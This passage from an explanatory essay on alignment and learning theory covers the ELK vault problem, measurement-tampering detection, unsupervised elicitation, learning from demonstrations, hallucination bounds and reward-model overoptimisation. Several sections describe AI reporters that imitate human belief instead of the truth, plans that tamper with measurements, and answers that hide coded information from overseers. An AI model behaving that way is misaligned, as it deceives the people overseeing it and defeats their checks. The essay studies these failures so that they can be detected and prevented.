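1. Every label then states both the truth and what a person believes.
2. The direct translator outputs the truth, so it matches every label.
3. The human simulator outputs what a person would believe, so it also matches every label.
4. The training loss depends only on the outputs and the labels, so it is the same for both.

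The two would fit another million labels of the same kind equally well, so which one the owners get depends on something else, such as which is simpler to represent or quicker to run.

Mistakes break the tie in favour of the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases, and clever tampering fools them in 100.

| Reporter | Matches the labels | Matches the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 99% | 100% |
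| Human simulator | 100% | 99% |

A learner that minimizes mistakes on the labelled sample will choose the human simulator. Increasing the sample to a million labels would raise the number of labels that count against the direct translator from 100 to 10,000. The annotators also cannot remove the bad labels, because they are confident of their answers in exactly the cases where the tampering has fooled them.

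These mistakes do so much damage because they are predictable. Whether tampering fools a person depends on the footage, which the human simulator has. If the annotators had instead pressed the wrong button in 100 random cases, neither reporter could have predicted which ones, and both would have matched 99% of the labels. A strong model may also represent human judgment very well, which is the imitation saliency that Burns and colleagues worried about.

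Testing on new cases would not expose the problem if the same people labelled them. The human simulator matches every label, so the PAC guarantee holds, even in its realizable version. The learner still misses the target, even though a ground truth exists.

The human simulator gives a wrong answer in only one in a hundred of the labelled cases. It could be wrong far more often in use, because the AI searches for plans whose footage looks good, and these include plans that fool people. If 300 of the 1,000 plans the AI selects involve a hidden theft, the human simulator will still report that the diamond is safe in all 1,000.

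### Better labels

One remedy is to collect correct labels for cases that would fool an observer. A person could operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then label what really happened. An observer may never think of a software flaw that the operator knowingly exploits, so a reporter that imitates the observer would get some labels wrong.

Christiano and colleagues answer that training might instead produce a simulator of a more thorough observer, who checks for every flaw a person could think of. This simulator would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

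AI assistants could help people understand more, for instance through debate. The same objection then applies to a simulator of these better-informed people, unless they learn everything the predictor has learned. Teaching them all of it may take too much computation, because explaining a discovery to people can take much more than training a network to use it. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds only slightly to the computation needed to train the AI.

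### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If the labels cannot distinguish the reporters, developers could add a term to the training loss that penalizes the human simulator more heavily. Christiano and colleagues examine such ideas on paper, as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation where it would fail. A single plausible situation defeats the method, even if it is unlikely.

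A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator over the human simulator only if translating the predictor's representation of the world into human terms is simpler than modeling human reasoning. The complexity of human reasoning is fixed, but the translation can become more complex as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the rule for counting the people in a room may be more complicated than a model of how people think.

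Developers could also penalise computing time to favour the direct translator, which can reuse results the predictor has already computed. This fails if imitating human reasoning about the training cases takes less time than searching a huge predictor. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as less conclusive, because harder training cases might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

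A related idea is to penalise reporters for using the later stages of the predictor's calculations, because the predictor should work out that a thief takes the diamond before it works out what the footage will show. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera, and later takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the thief may or may not take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible may therefore report what people will believe.

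In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center asked the public for better proposals and received 197. According to its *ELK prize results*, the Center awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, and had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposal.

One family of proposals would make the reporter useless for predicting humans. A human simulator contains a model of human reasoning, so another AI should be able to adapt it to predict other things about people, such as how unsure they would be. Developers could penalise any reporter that helps with this. The counterexample is a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers but in a form from which the other AI cannot extract the model of human reasoning. If human simulation is much simpler than translation, even the scrambled simulator may be simpler than a translator.

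Another family would reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. But the reporter could pass on this information in code, by varying its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The second AI could learn to read the code.

A third approach starts with a weak predictor, for which direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, and updates the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. This could fail when the predictor acquires a new way of representing the world, because adding a human simulator for the new part might take a smaller change to the reporter than extending the translation.

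Most of these counterexamples assume that imitating human judgment is easier than translating the predictor's calculations. We need experiments to find out whether that is true of real models.

### Looking for tampering in a small model

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond, and a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then check the vault's contents for a diamond's shine and hardness and for the word "Diamond". In one example of tampering, the robber removes the diamond, a hard rock passes the hardness check, and altered code makes the other two checks pass.

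The researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters to predict the measurements. The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, which were simple enough for the measurements to be reliable, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements wrongly indicated a diamond. The researchers then tried to tell from the model's internal representations whether the diamond was really there, without using true labels for the untrusted programs.

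Their most successful idea was to learn from tampering that had partly failed. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to distinguish these contradictory cases from the trusted ones, then used it on cases where all three measurements were positive.

They scored methods by AUROC, which here is the probability that a method rates a random real diamond above a random fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This probe reached 0.93. Another probe, trained to tell trusted from untrusted programs among those with three positive measurements, reached 0.91.

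These figures show that a small model can contain usable information about tampering even when it is trained only to predict the measurements. But the methods did worse on the other three datasets. They helped on stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, though they were far from perfect, and they helped less on an artificial task about edited texts. None beat the simplest baselines on computer functions that may pass their tests and still be wrong. The last two datasets contain no cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence behind, but Roger and colleagues are unsure whether this explains the results.

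*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting measurement tampering is more likely to be solvable than the general problem. Developers have several measurements to compare, whereas most weak-to-strong experiments provide a single weak label for each example.

### Doing without human labels

If human labels favour the human simulator, another option is not to use any. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that makes most sense to a pretrained model. It gives each set a score:

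score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides each label in turn and has the model estimate its probability from all the other labelled examples. It then adds the logarithms of these probabilities. For three labels, the total is −0.32 if the model gives each a probability of 90%, and −2.08 if it can only guess at 50% each. Labels that all follow one concept, such as "this sum is correct", therefore score higher than a random mixture.

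Labelling everything "true" would also be predictable, so ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct. The constant α sets the balance between predictability and this penalty. The search typically starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it.

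Models trained on ICM's labels judged factual claims and solutions to math problems as well as models trained on true labels did. They beat models trained on crowdworkers' labels at choosing the better of two chat replies. A reward model trained using ICM on data from the development of Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels.

The test closest to the vault case was guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time and ICM 80%, the same accuracy as training on true labels. The model could extract information from the posts that human readers missed, and ICM elicited it without reproducing their mistakes.

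ICM depends on the right concept being prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than chance at recovering that preference when the instructions asked only which poem was better. The vault presents a similar danger, because "what a person would believe" is also a coherent concept. Labels that followed it could be highly predictable and free of contradictions, and nothing in the score favours true labels over them.

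### When another concept is more prominent than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions in which such methods fail. They tested several ways of finding the truth without labels, as well as training on easy labelled questions, the vault owners' original plan. In place of ICM, they used a method that takes less compute and was about as accurate in earlier work. It repeatedly gives a model its own labels as examples.

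In one experiment, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. The researchers added a statement that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, which lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation, which is presumably less prominent to the model, usually lowered it by less than 5 points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than whether they were true.

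The methods also had trouble detecting malicious computer commands when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. No method that learned from these examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained instead on easy labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. In a third test, which mixed mathematics with political value judgments, the methods were about as confident about the value judgments as about the mathematics.

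Canavan and colleagues warn that without true labels to reveal such failures, a method could keep failing unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe.

### Average cases and worst cases

The counterexamples in the ELK report show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. Optimists reply that training on easy questions may produce honest reporters in practice. Some also expect people to rely on weaker AIs, whose work they can still check, until those AIs help find a better solution. Christiano and colleagues study the worst case because a method that works on today's models might fail with little warning soon after AI surpasses people.

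Roger and colleagues are more hopeful about the average case. They argue that reliably detecting tampering would be enough for nearly all questions about concrete, measurable outcomes, such as whether a power plant is really generating electricity. It would help less with work like alignment research, where people may not recognise progress until they see a complete solution.

The evidence so far supports some optimism about particular tasks, but not about any one method. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests detectors meant to flag unusual internal activity in models with deliberately built-in quirks. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that they may be useful when the stakes are low.

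A recent experiment resembles one of the prize proposals. The proposal was to train a model on the judgments of better and better evaluators, tell it which evaluator gave each judgment, and then ask it for the judgment of a perfect evaluator. The Center objected that the model might learn only how the evaluators in its data behave, and respond badly to a description of a perfect evaluator, which could never have produced any data.

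Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested a small version of the idea. A model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, while the reward for correcting the user was always 1. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. When the prompt then described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement. The test was also easier than the vault, because correcting the user already earned more reward whenever the reward for agreeing was below 1, whereas the vault's owners have no evaluator who can reward the truth about undetectable tampering.

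A reporter that is accurate on average may still be unsafe to use in a search for plans. Suppose it misses 4% of hidden thefts. If the AI considers 100 plans that involve a hidden theft, and the reporter's errors on them are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one will pass as safe. The AI may then choose that plan if its footage looks best. Roger and colleagues used a fixed set of programs, so their results do not show how well the probes would work against an AI rewarded in training for getting past them.

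## Open-ended answers: many correct outputs, one demonstration

In the vault example, every question had one true answer, which the owners could not see. People who train a model to write proofs, programs or replies can often recognise a good answer, but each prompt has many good answers, and the training data include only one of them.

Developers train on such data by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to give the demonstrated text a high probability. This treats the demonstration as a label to predict, which is the wrong task. Suppose a programming exercise has ten equally good solutions, and the demonstrator picks one at random each time. A model that always writes the same good solution succeeds every time but matches the demonstration only 10% of the time. If every mismatch counts as an error, as in ordinary classification, its error rate is 90%, and no model can do better.

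*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures success by whether the model's own answer is correct. The paper illustrates how this differs from imitating the demonstrator with an extreme case in which every answer to every question is correct. A learner can then answer correctly without any data. But if there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data would let it reproduce how a particular demonstrator chooses among the answers.

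### A simple demonstrator or a simple standard

With demonstrations, the assumption that keeps a learner from merely memorising can concern either the demonstrator or the standard of correctness:

- *A simple demonstrator.* The demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class Π of limited size.
- *A simple standard.* The reward function, which determines the correct answers, belongs to a known class R of limited size. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way.

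Joshi and colleagues prefer the second assumption, because modeling what makes a solution to a mathematics problem correct is different from modeling how particular students write solutions. They also show that the second assumption is weaker if the demonstrator is always right. For each policy in Π, we can define a standard that accepts exactly the answers this policy might give, so a small Π leads to a small R. But a small R does not imply a small Π. With 100 prompts and three correct answers to each, a single standard is compatible with more than 10^84 demonstrators, even if we count only those who choose evenly from some subset of the correct answers.

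Supervised fine-tuning is a form of *maximum likelihood*, which selects the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. This works well if the demonstrator is simple and always right, and the error then shrinks at least as fast as log|Π|/m, where m is the number of demonstrations. If the standard is simple but the demonstrator is not, maximum likelihood can fail even when R contains just two standards.

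Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B. Under the strict standard only A is correct, and under the lenient standard both are. The strict standard is the true one, so every demonstration is A. Maximum likelihood chooses among all policies whose answers are all correct under at least one of the standards. The demonstrations determine the chosen policy's answers to the questions they cover, but a policy fits them equally well whether it answers A or B to a new question. Maximum likelihood may therefore select a policy that is wrong on every new question, although always answering A would be correct under both standards.

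Maximum likelihood can still fail even if we consider only one policy for each standard, which chooses evenly among all the answers that the standard accepts. Suppose there is one question with 200 possible answers. The true standard accepts answer 1 and answers 101 to 200, and the false standard accepts answers 1 to 100. The demonstrator always gives answer 1. The true standard's policy gives this answer with probability 1/101, and the false standard's policy gives it with probability 1/100. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false standard's policy, which is right only 1% of the time, and each additional demonstration increases that policy's likelihood relative to the true standard's policy.

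These examples show that a simple standard is not enough to guarantee that maximum likelihood succeeds. They do not show that fine-tuned language models fail in the same way, because a real network has tendencies of its own that affect how it answers new prompts, and it need not spread its answers evenly.

### A learner that never finds out whether it was right

Joshi and colleagues give another learner that does have such a guarantee. A simpler learner, majority voting, discards every standard that rejects a demonstration, then gives the answer that the largest number of remaining standards accept. This works eventually, but each mistake may eliminate only one standard, so with a million standards the learner could make almost half a million mistakes.

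Their improved learner gives each standard a weight, which starts at 1. For each prompt, it gives the answer with the most total weight behind it. It then sees a demonstration, but nobody tells it whether its own answer was also correct. It updates the weights as follows:

- If a standard rejects the demonstration, its weight becomes 0.
- If a standard accepts both the demonstration and the learner's answer, its weight stays the same.
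- If a standard accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer, its weight doubles.

Suppose there are four standards and two possible proofs, P and Q. The learner writes P, which is correct under three of the standards, and the demonstrator then shows Q.

| Standard | Accepts P | Accepts Q | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
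| 3 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | no | yes | 1 | 2 |

The total weight has fallen from 4 to 3. It can never rise, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it. The standards that accept only the demonstration therefore weigh no more than those that accept only the learner's answer, so doubling the first group's weights adds no more than setting the second group's to 0 removes.

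The true standard accepts every demonstration, so its weight never falls, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the initial total of |R|. The learner therefore makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, which is 19 for a million standards.

To obtain a guarantee for new prompts, Joshi and colleagues run this learner once through the training data and keep the policy from every stage. For each new prompt they pick one of these policies at random. If the demonstrator is always right, the number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε grows with

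(log|R| + log(1/δ)) / ε

This bound has the same form as the one for the forum's filter, though with larger constants. It does not depend on the number of correct answers, and it holds even if the demonstrator chooses each demonstration in response to earlier ones. If the demonstrator sometimes gives poor answers, the learner can still come within ε of the demonstrator's performance, but the number of demonstrations it needs may grow with 1/ε².

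The learner can answer correctly without discovering the true standard. In the example with answers A and B, demonstrations of A cannot distinguish the strict standard from the lenient one, but answering A is correct under both. This is an advantage over trying to recover the demonstrator's reward function, which demonstrations alone may not determine.

The guarantee covers only the amount of data needed, not the computation. Keeping a weight for every standard is impossible with a large neural network, as is trying out every filter. The analysis also treats a whole text as a single choice, so it leaves out the errors that can build up when a system imitates an expert over many steps.

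### Choosing among candidates

Some systems generate several candidate responses to a prompt and then select one. Hanneke, Wang and Xu, whose work on this problem introduced the alignment dimension, assume that a *reference policy* produces an acceptable response with probability at least γ. The training data consist of prompts with several responses from this policy. The supervisor marks each response as acceptable or unacceptable, which provides more information than a single demonstration.

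The *alignment dimension* of a class of reward functions measures how freely its members can differ on which of two responses to accept. Take a list of prompts, each with a pair of responses (the same prompt may appear more than once). The class *shatters* these pairs if, for every way of picking one response from each pair, some reward function in the class accepts all the picked responses and rejects all the others. The alignment dimension is the largest number of pairs that the class can shatter.

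The alignment dimension differs from the VC dimension because selecting a good response can be much easier than classifying every response. Suppose a chatbot can answer each medical question with either a cautious reply or a bold one. Every reward function in the class accepts the cautious reply, and the class includes every possible pattern of acceptable and unacceptable bold replies across infinitely many questions. A finite sample can't show which of the other bold replies are acceptable, so the VC dimension is infinite. But a system can select a good reply without any training data. It chooses the cautious reply if that is among the candidates, and otherwise the bold one, which must be acceptable if any candidate is. The alignment dimension is 0, since no reward function accepts the bold reply and rejects the cautious one.

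Ordinary empirical risk minimisation can fail here. Even when the bold reply is never acceptable, a reward function can match all the labels and still rate it acceptable for every question outside the sample. The system would then treat both replies as acceptable and might choose the bold one every time.

The candidates must include at least one acceptable response for any selection method to work. If each candidate is acceptable with probability at least γ, all k of them are unacceptable with probability at most (1 − γ)^k, which is at most e^(−γk). To keep this below ε, it is enough to have

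k ≥ (1/γ) ln(1/ε)

For γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this is 5 × 4.605, or about 23.03, so 24 candidates are enough. The system must also select correctly, so Hanneke, Wang and Xu allow half of the error for having no acceptable candidate and half for selecting badly, which raises the number to 27.

Their learner trains a model to compare two responses, using only pairs in which exactly one is acceptable. It then compares every candidate with every other and selects the one with the most wins. Suppose that 5 of 27 candidates are acceptable and the model correctly compares every acceptable candidate with every unacceptable one. Each acceptable candidate then beats all 22 unacceptable ones. An unacceptable candidate can beat only the other 21 unacceptable ones, so the winner must be acceptable, regardless of how the model compares two acceptable candidates or two unacceptable ones.

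However, the comparisons need to be very accurate. There are 351 pairs among 27 candidates, so the proof allows the model to make such a mistake on only about one random pair in 70,000. The number of training prompts in the bound grows with k²/ε.

A more familiar method is to learn a score for each response and select the highest-scoring candidate, though this can go wrong when the score is faulty. Hanneke, Wang and Xu show that yes-or-no scores can be inadequate even for an easy task. Suppose responses range from most cautious to boldest, and are acceptable up to a cut-off that varies from prompt to prompt. Choosing the most cautious candidate always works if any candidate is acceptable. But a learner that has to decide in advance which responses are acceptable does not know the cut-off for a new prompt, so it may accept both or neither of two candidates on opposite sides of it. Hanneke,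 Wang and Xu leave open whether a graded score would solve the problem in general.

The theorem also assumes that rewards are binary and that the class is realizable. Binary rewards suit code that has to pass a set of tests better than they suit advice, where some acceptable replies are much better than others.

### What a demonstrator can leave out

A single demonstration can also leave out information that other kinds of feedback would reveal immediately. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of training data. For each training question, the learner may see all the correct answers, find out whether one answer of its own is correct, or see one correct answer that a demonstrator has chosen.

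Their central example has three labels, which we can think of as programming languages. A company's policy takes one of two forms:

- Language 1 is acceptable for every task. So is exactly one of languages 2 and 3, and which one it is varies from task to task without any pattern.
- Language 1 is never acceptable, and languages 2 and 3 are both acceptable for every task.

A learner can identify which form the policy takes by seeing the full set of acceptable languages for one task, or by testing language 1 on a single task. It can then always use language 1 if the policy takes the first form, and always use language 2 if it takes the second.

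Now suppose the learner sees only programs by a demonstrator who never uses language 1 and mixes languages 2 and 3 without a pattern. Language 1 may be forbidden, with the demonstrator alternating at random between the other two, or it may be allowed and the demonstrator happens to avoid it. The data look the same either way. If the learner uses language 1 on new tasks, it is always wrong in the first situation. If it uses language 2 or 3, it is wrong half the time in the second. Its best strategy is to use language 1 a third of the time, which limits its expected error to one third in both situations. More demonstrations do not help with unseen tasks.

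This does not contradict the guarantee by Joshi and colleagues, which depends on the number of possible standards. With n tasks there are 2^n + 1 possible policies here, so log|R| grows with n, and the learner may have to see most of the tasks.

Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues identify exactly when demonstrations are enough. They consider groups of up to ℓ + 1 standards, where ℓ is the largest number of correct answers any question can have. A group's intersection is the set of answers to each question that all its standards accept. If a demonstrator gives only these answers, the learner can't tell the standards apart, so it needs answers that are correct under all of them. A class of standards is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the class of all such intersections is learnable from full sets of correct answers. In the programming example, a policy that allows language 1 and the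 policy that forbids it share exactly one acceptable language for each task. It is language 2 or 3 in an arbitrary pattern, which nobody can learn.

To see why groups of ℓ + 1 are large enough, suppose that several standards have no correct answer in common for some question. Any one of them accepts at most ℓ answers, and each of those answers is rejected by at least one of the others. That standard, together with one rejecting standard for each of its answers, forms a group of at most ℓ + 1 with no answer in common.

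### How much data one demonstration per question can cost

A class that can be learned from demonstrations may still need far more data than it would with other feedback. For a finite set of k possible labels, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues prove the following bounds, shown here without logarithmic factors or the dependence on δ. d is a generalised *Natarajan dimension*, which extends the VC dimension to more than two labels. In the last row, d is the dimension of the class of intersections.

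| What the learner sees for each question | Examples that suffice for an error of ε |
|---|---|
| All correct answers | d/ε |
| Whether one answer of its own is correct | kd/ε |
| One correct answer from a demonstrator | d/ε^ℓ |

With up to three correct answers per question, halving the error can require eight times as many demonstrations, but only about twice as many examples that list every correct answer. Some classes are easier, but no learner can improve on the exponent ℓ in the worst case.

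To see where the exponent comes from, imagine a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points, where each point is a question with possible answers 1, 2 and 3. Each answer has its own hidden slice, containing one point in 100, and is correct everywhere outside it. Every point also has a guaranteed answer, either 1 or 2, which is correct even inside that answer's slice. The demonstrator always gives the guaranteed answer, which varies from point to point without any pattern.

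The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations where the slices are. At a new point, answer 1 is wrong if the point lies in the slice for answer 1 and the guaranteed answer is 2. The chance of this is 1 in 200. Answer 2 has the same chance of being wrong, and answer 3 has a 1 in 100 chance. The learner can avoid this risk only at those of the million points it has already seen. On a grid with sides of 200, the risk is half as large, but there are eight million points.

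A demonstrator who deliberately gives the least informative answers is a worst case. Real demonstrators vary, and might often give answers that reveal the slices. But they also have habits, and when a kind of answer is missing from the data, developers usually cannot tell whether it is wrong or nobody happened to write it. Asking the supervisor to check one of the model's own answers can settle this when more demonstrations cannot.

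### Which classical results survive

If a finite class contains the true standard, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the class size, as in ordinary PAC learning. But choosing any function that fits the data is no longer enough, even when the class contains only two standards. When there are finitely many labels, and the learner either sees all the correct answers for each example or can test its own, a class is learnable exactly when its generalised Natarajan dimension is finite, rather than its original Natarajan dimension.

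When there are infinitely many possible labels and a question can have several correct answers, a new dimension is needed to determine which classes are learnable. If each question has one correct answer, a class is learnable exactly when its *DS dimension*, named after Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, is finite. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues show that the natural extension of this dimension fails as soon as questions can have two correct answers. One of their classes has a dimension of 1 but is not learnable from full sets, and another has an infinite dimension but is learnable. The extension is based on groups of standards with no answer in common, but such a conflict may hardly affect the learner's error. If 99 of 100 standards accept answer 1, a learner that gives this answer is wrong under only one of them. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues therefore introduce the *packed dimension*,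 which requires many separate conflicts, each of which makes the learner wrong under at least one standard.

Another classical result fails for demonstrations. In ordinary classification, every class learnable in the realizable setting is also learnable in the agnostic one, where no function in the class has to be perfect. Suppose a class contains three standards for a single question, which accept the answers {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} respectively. Two-thirds of the time, answers 1 and 2 are both correct, and the rest of the time only 3 is. The demonstrator picks a correct answer at random, so each answer appears a third of the time.

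The best standard in the class, {1, 2}, is wrong about the correct set a third of the time. A learner that answers 1 or 2 has the same error rate, but one that answers 3 is wrong two-thirds of the time. The demonstrations would look identical if 1 or 2 were the answer with the higher error rate instead. However much data it has, any learner gives at least one of the three answers at least a third of the time, and if that answer is the one with the higher error rate, the learner's error is at least 1/9 above that of the best standard.

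*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies learners that answer questions one after another. It measures regret, the number of mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best standard in the class. In one class of just three standards, regret can grow in proportion to the number of questions if the learner sees only one correct answer each time. If the learner also finds out whether its own answer was correct, its regret grows at most roughly with the square root of that number. If it sees all the correct answers, its regret for this class stays below a fixed limit. Pour and colleagues note that a chatbot may get the second kind of feedback when users indicate whether a reply is acceptable.

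The VC dimension and its relatives depend only on finite parts of a class. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues prove that no such quantity can distinguish the learnable classes from the others if the number of correct answers is unlimited, even when the learner sees full sets of correct answers.

The proof uses an infinite series of question types. Questions of the first type have three possible answers, those of the second have four, and so on, and every question has exactly one wrong answer. Each type has an unlearnable class of standards, because the wrong answer to a new question can be unpredictable. But combining finitely many standards from each type gives a learnable class. Random guessing works well enough on the later types, where only a small fraction of answers are wrong, and the earlier types have only finitely many unusual questions to learn. If a dimension were infinite for each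 unlearnable class, it would have to take arbitrarily large values on finite sets of standards from that class. It would then be infinite for some combination of these sets, even though that combination is learnable.

This matters for essays and proofs, which have no obvious limit on the number of correct versions. Such tasks may still be learnable. The bound by Joshi and colleagues applies to finite classes however many answers are correct, but there is no general test of learnability for infinite classes.

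### Returning several answers

A system that may return several answers can need much less data. Benchmarks for code and mathematics often use *pass@k*, which counts a system as successful if at least one of its k answers is correct. If demonstrations are always correct and there are a million possible standards, an extension of the weighting method makes at most 6 mistakes when it gives nine answers per question, and at most 19 when it gives one.

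The benefit of returning several answers is greater when the demonstrator is unreliable. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) considers a question with two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the correct one 52% of the time. A learner that must return one answer and succeed at least 51% of the time needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations to work out which answer the demonstrator slightly favours. If the learner can return two answers, it returns both and needs no demonstrations.

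In general, allowing k ≥ 2 answers reduces the worst-case number of demonstrations from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, however poor the demonstrator is. Increasing k further also divides the part of the bound that depends on the number of standards by log k. Chakraborty and Ma show that this second benefit can disappear if one policy must match the demonstrator under every standard in the class at once.

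In these results, a list of answers counts as a success if any answer in it is correct. That is reasonable for programs a computer can test or proofs it can check. For medical advice, someone still has to choose among the answers, and a patient who receives two contradictory ones may be no better off.

### Why imitating valid text produces errors

In pretraining, a model also learns from examples without labels for the alternatives, since a text corpus shows what people wrote but not which other outputs would have been wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model trained this way will tend to produce falsehoods even if everything in the corpus is true. The proof relates generation to a yes-or-no classification problem called Is-It-Valid.

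Half of the examples in this problem come from the training text, which is all valid, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can act as a classifier for them. If E is the set of plausible errors and V the set of valid texts, the classifier labels a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

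Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which is not its usual meaning in PAC learning. It is the difference between the share of training texts and the share of the model's own outputs that have a probability above the threshold.

In the proof, each of the two kinds of mistake a classifier can make implies errors in the model's output. Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the errors. The model outputs each of these with probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 10% of its output. Suppose the classifier also rejects 10% of the valid training text. If the model is well calibrated, about 10% of its output must also be texts below that threshold. When there are far fewer valid texts than errors, valid texts can account for very little of this 10%, so almost all of it is erroneous. The classification error is 10%, the average over the two halves, while the two shares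 of erroneous output add up to a generation error of at least about 20%.

With prompts, the second term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous ones. If the prompt asks for someone's birthday, the valid responses are the correct date and "I don't know". There are 364 wrong dates, so the term is only about 0.5%.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer those it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much remains unseen with a standard measure, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once (the *singleton rate*). If this rate is 20%, a well-calibrated base model should get roughly 20% or more of such questions wrong. With 100 million training examples, the exact lower bound is about 18%, minus any miscalibration.

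The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or answers such as "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the earlier bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus, which might suggest that more data could eliminate the problem. It also derives further lower bounds.

Kalai and colleagues' bound is compatible with the medical chatbot, which could select good replies even though nobody could learn to classify them, because the bound concerns models that try to reproduce the whole distribution of training text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it matches that distribution very poorly, so its δ is large. The bound therefore applies to base models, which pretraining tends to make well calibrated, and does not make errors inevitable in systems that only have to give one acceptable answer.

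Later training could therefore remove many of these errors, but the usual way of grading answers rewards guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model that is 10% sure of a birthday scores higher on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model in each prompt how sure it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a guess at 10% confidence loses 8 points on average and "I don't know" is better.

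## Reward models: a label predictor that is then optimised

When a system picks the best of several candidate responses, having more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is acceptable. But if the system picks by a flawed score, more candidates also make it more likely that a bad one scores highly. The standard way of training chatbots on human feedback carries this risk.

### From predicting labels to maximising a score

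Reinforcement learning from human feedback has two stages:

1. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Developers use the reward model to get better responses. In *best-of-n sampling*, the system generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the policy itself so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

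The first stage is ordinary label prediction, and PAC guarantees cover new pairs from the same source. The second stage changes the inputs. The reward model now has to be accurate on the responses it scores highest, which are not a random sample.

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses are bad, and the reward model scores each of them above every good response. If the system generates 100 responses and returns the highest-scoring one, it returns a bad response whenever the 100 include at least one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 10 responses it is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%.

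Testing the reward model on the policy's ordinary responses would barely reveal this problem. About 2% of random pairs contain one good and one bad response, so a reward model that misranks all of these pairs but ranks every other pair correctly is 98% accurate. If bad responses instead got the same range of scores as good ones, the reward model would misrank half of the mixed pairs and be 99% accurate. The highest-scoring of 100 responses would then be bad only 1% of the time, compared with 63% for the first reward model.

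Best-of-n sampling can make any kind of response up to n times as common. An error rate of ε on ordinary samples therefore guarantees only that the rate on selected ones is at most nε. To guarantee that at most 1% of responses selected from 100 candidates are bad, developers would need an error rate of about 0.01% on ordinary samples. This takes about 100 times as many labels as a 1% error rate by the formula for the forum's filter, and about 10,000 times as many by the agnostic bound.

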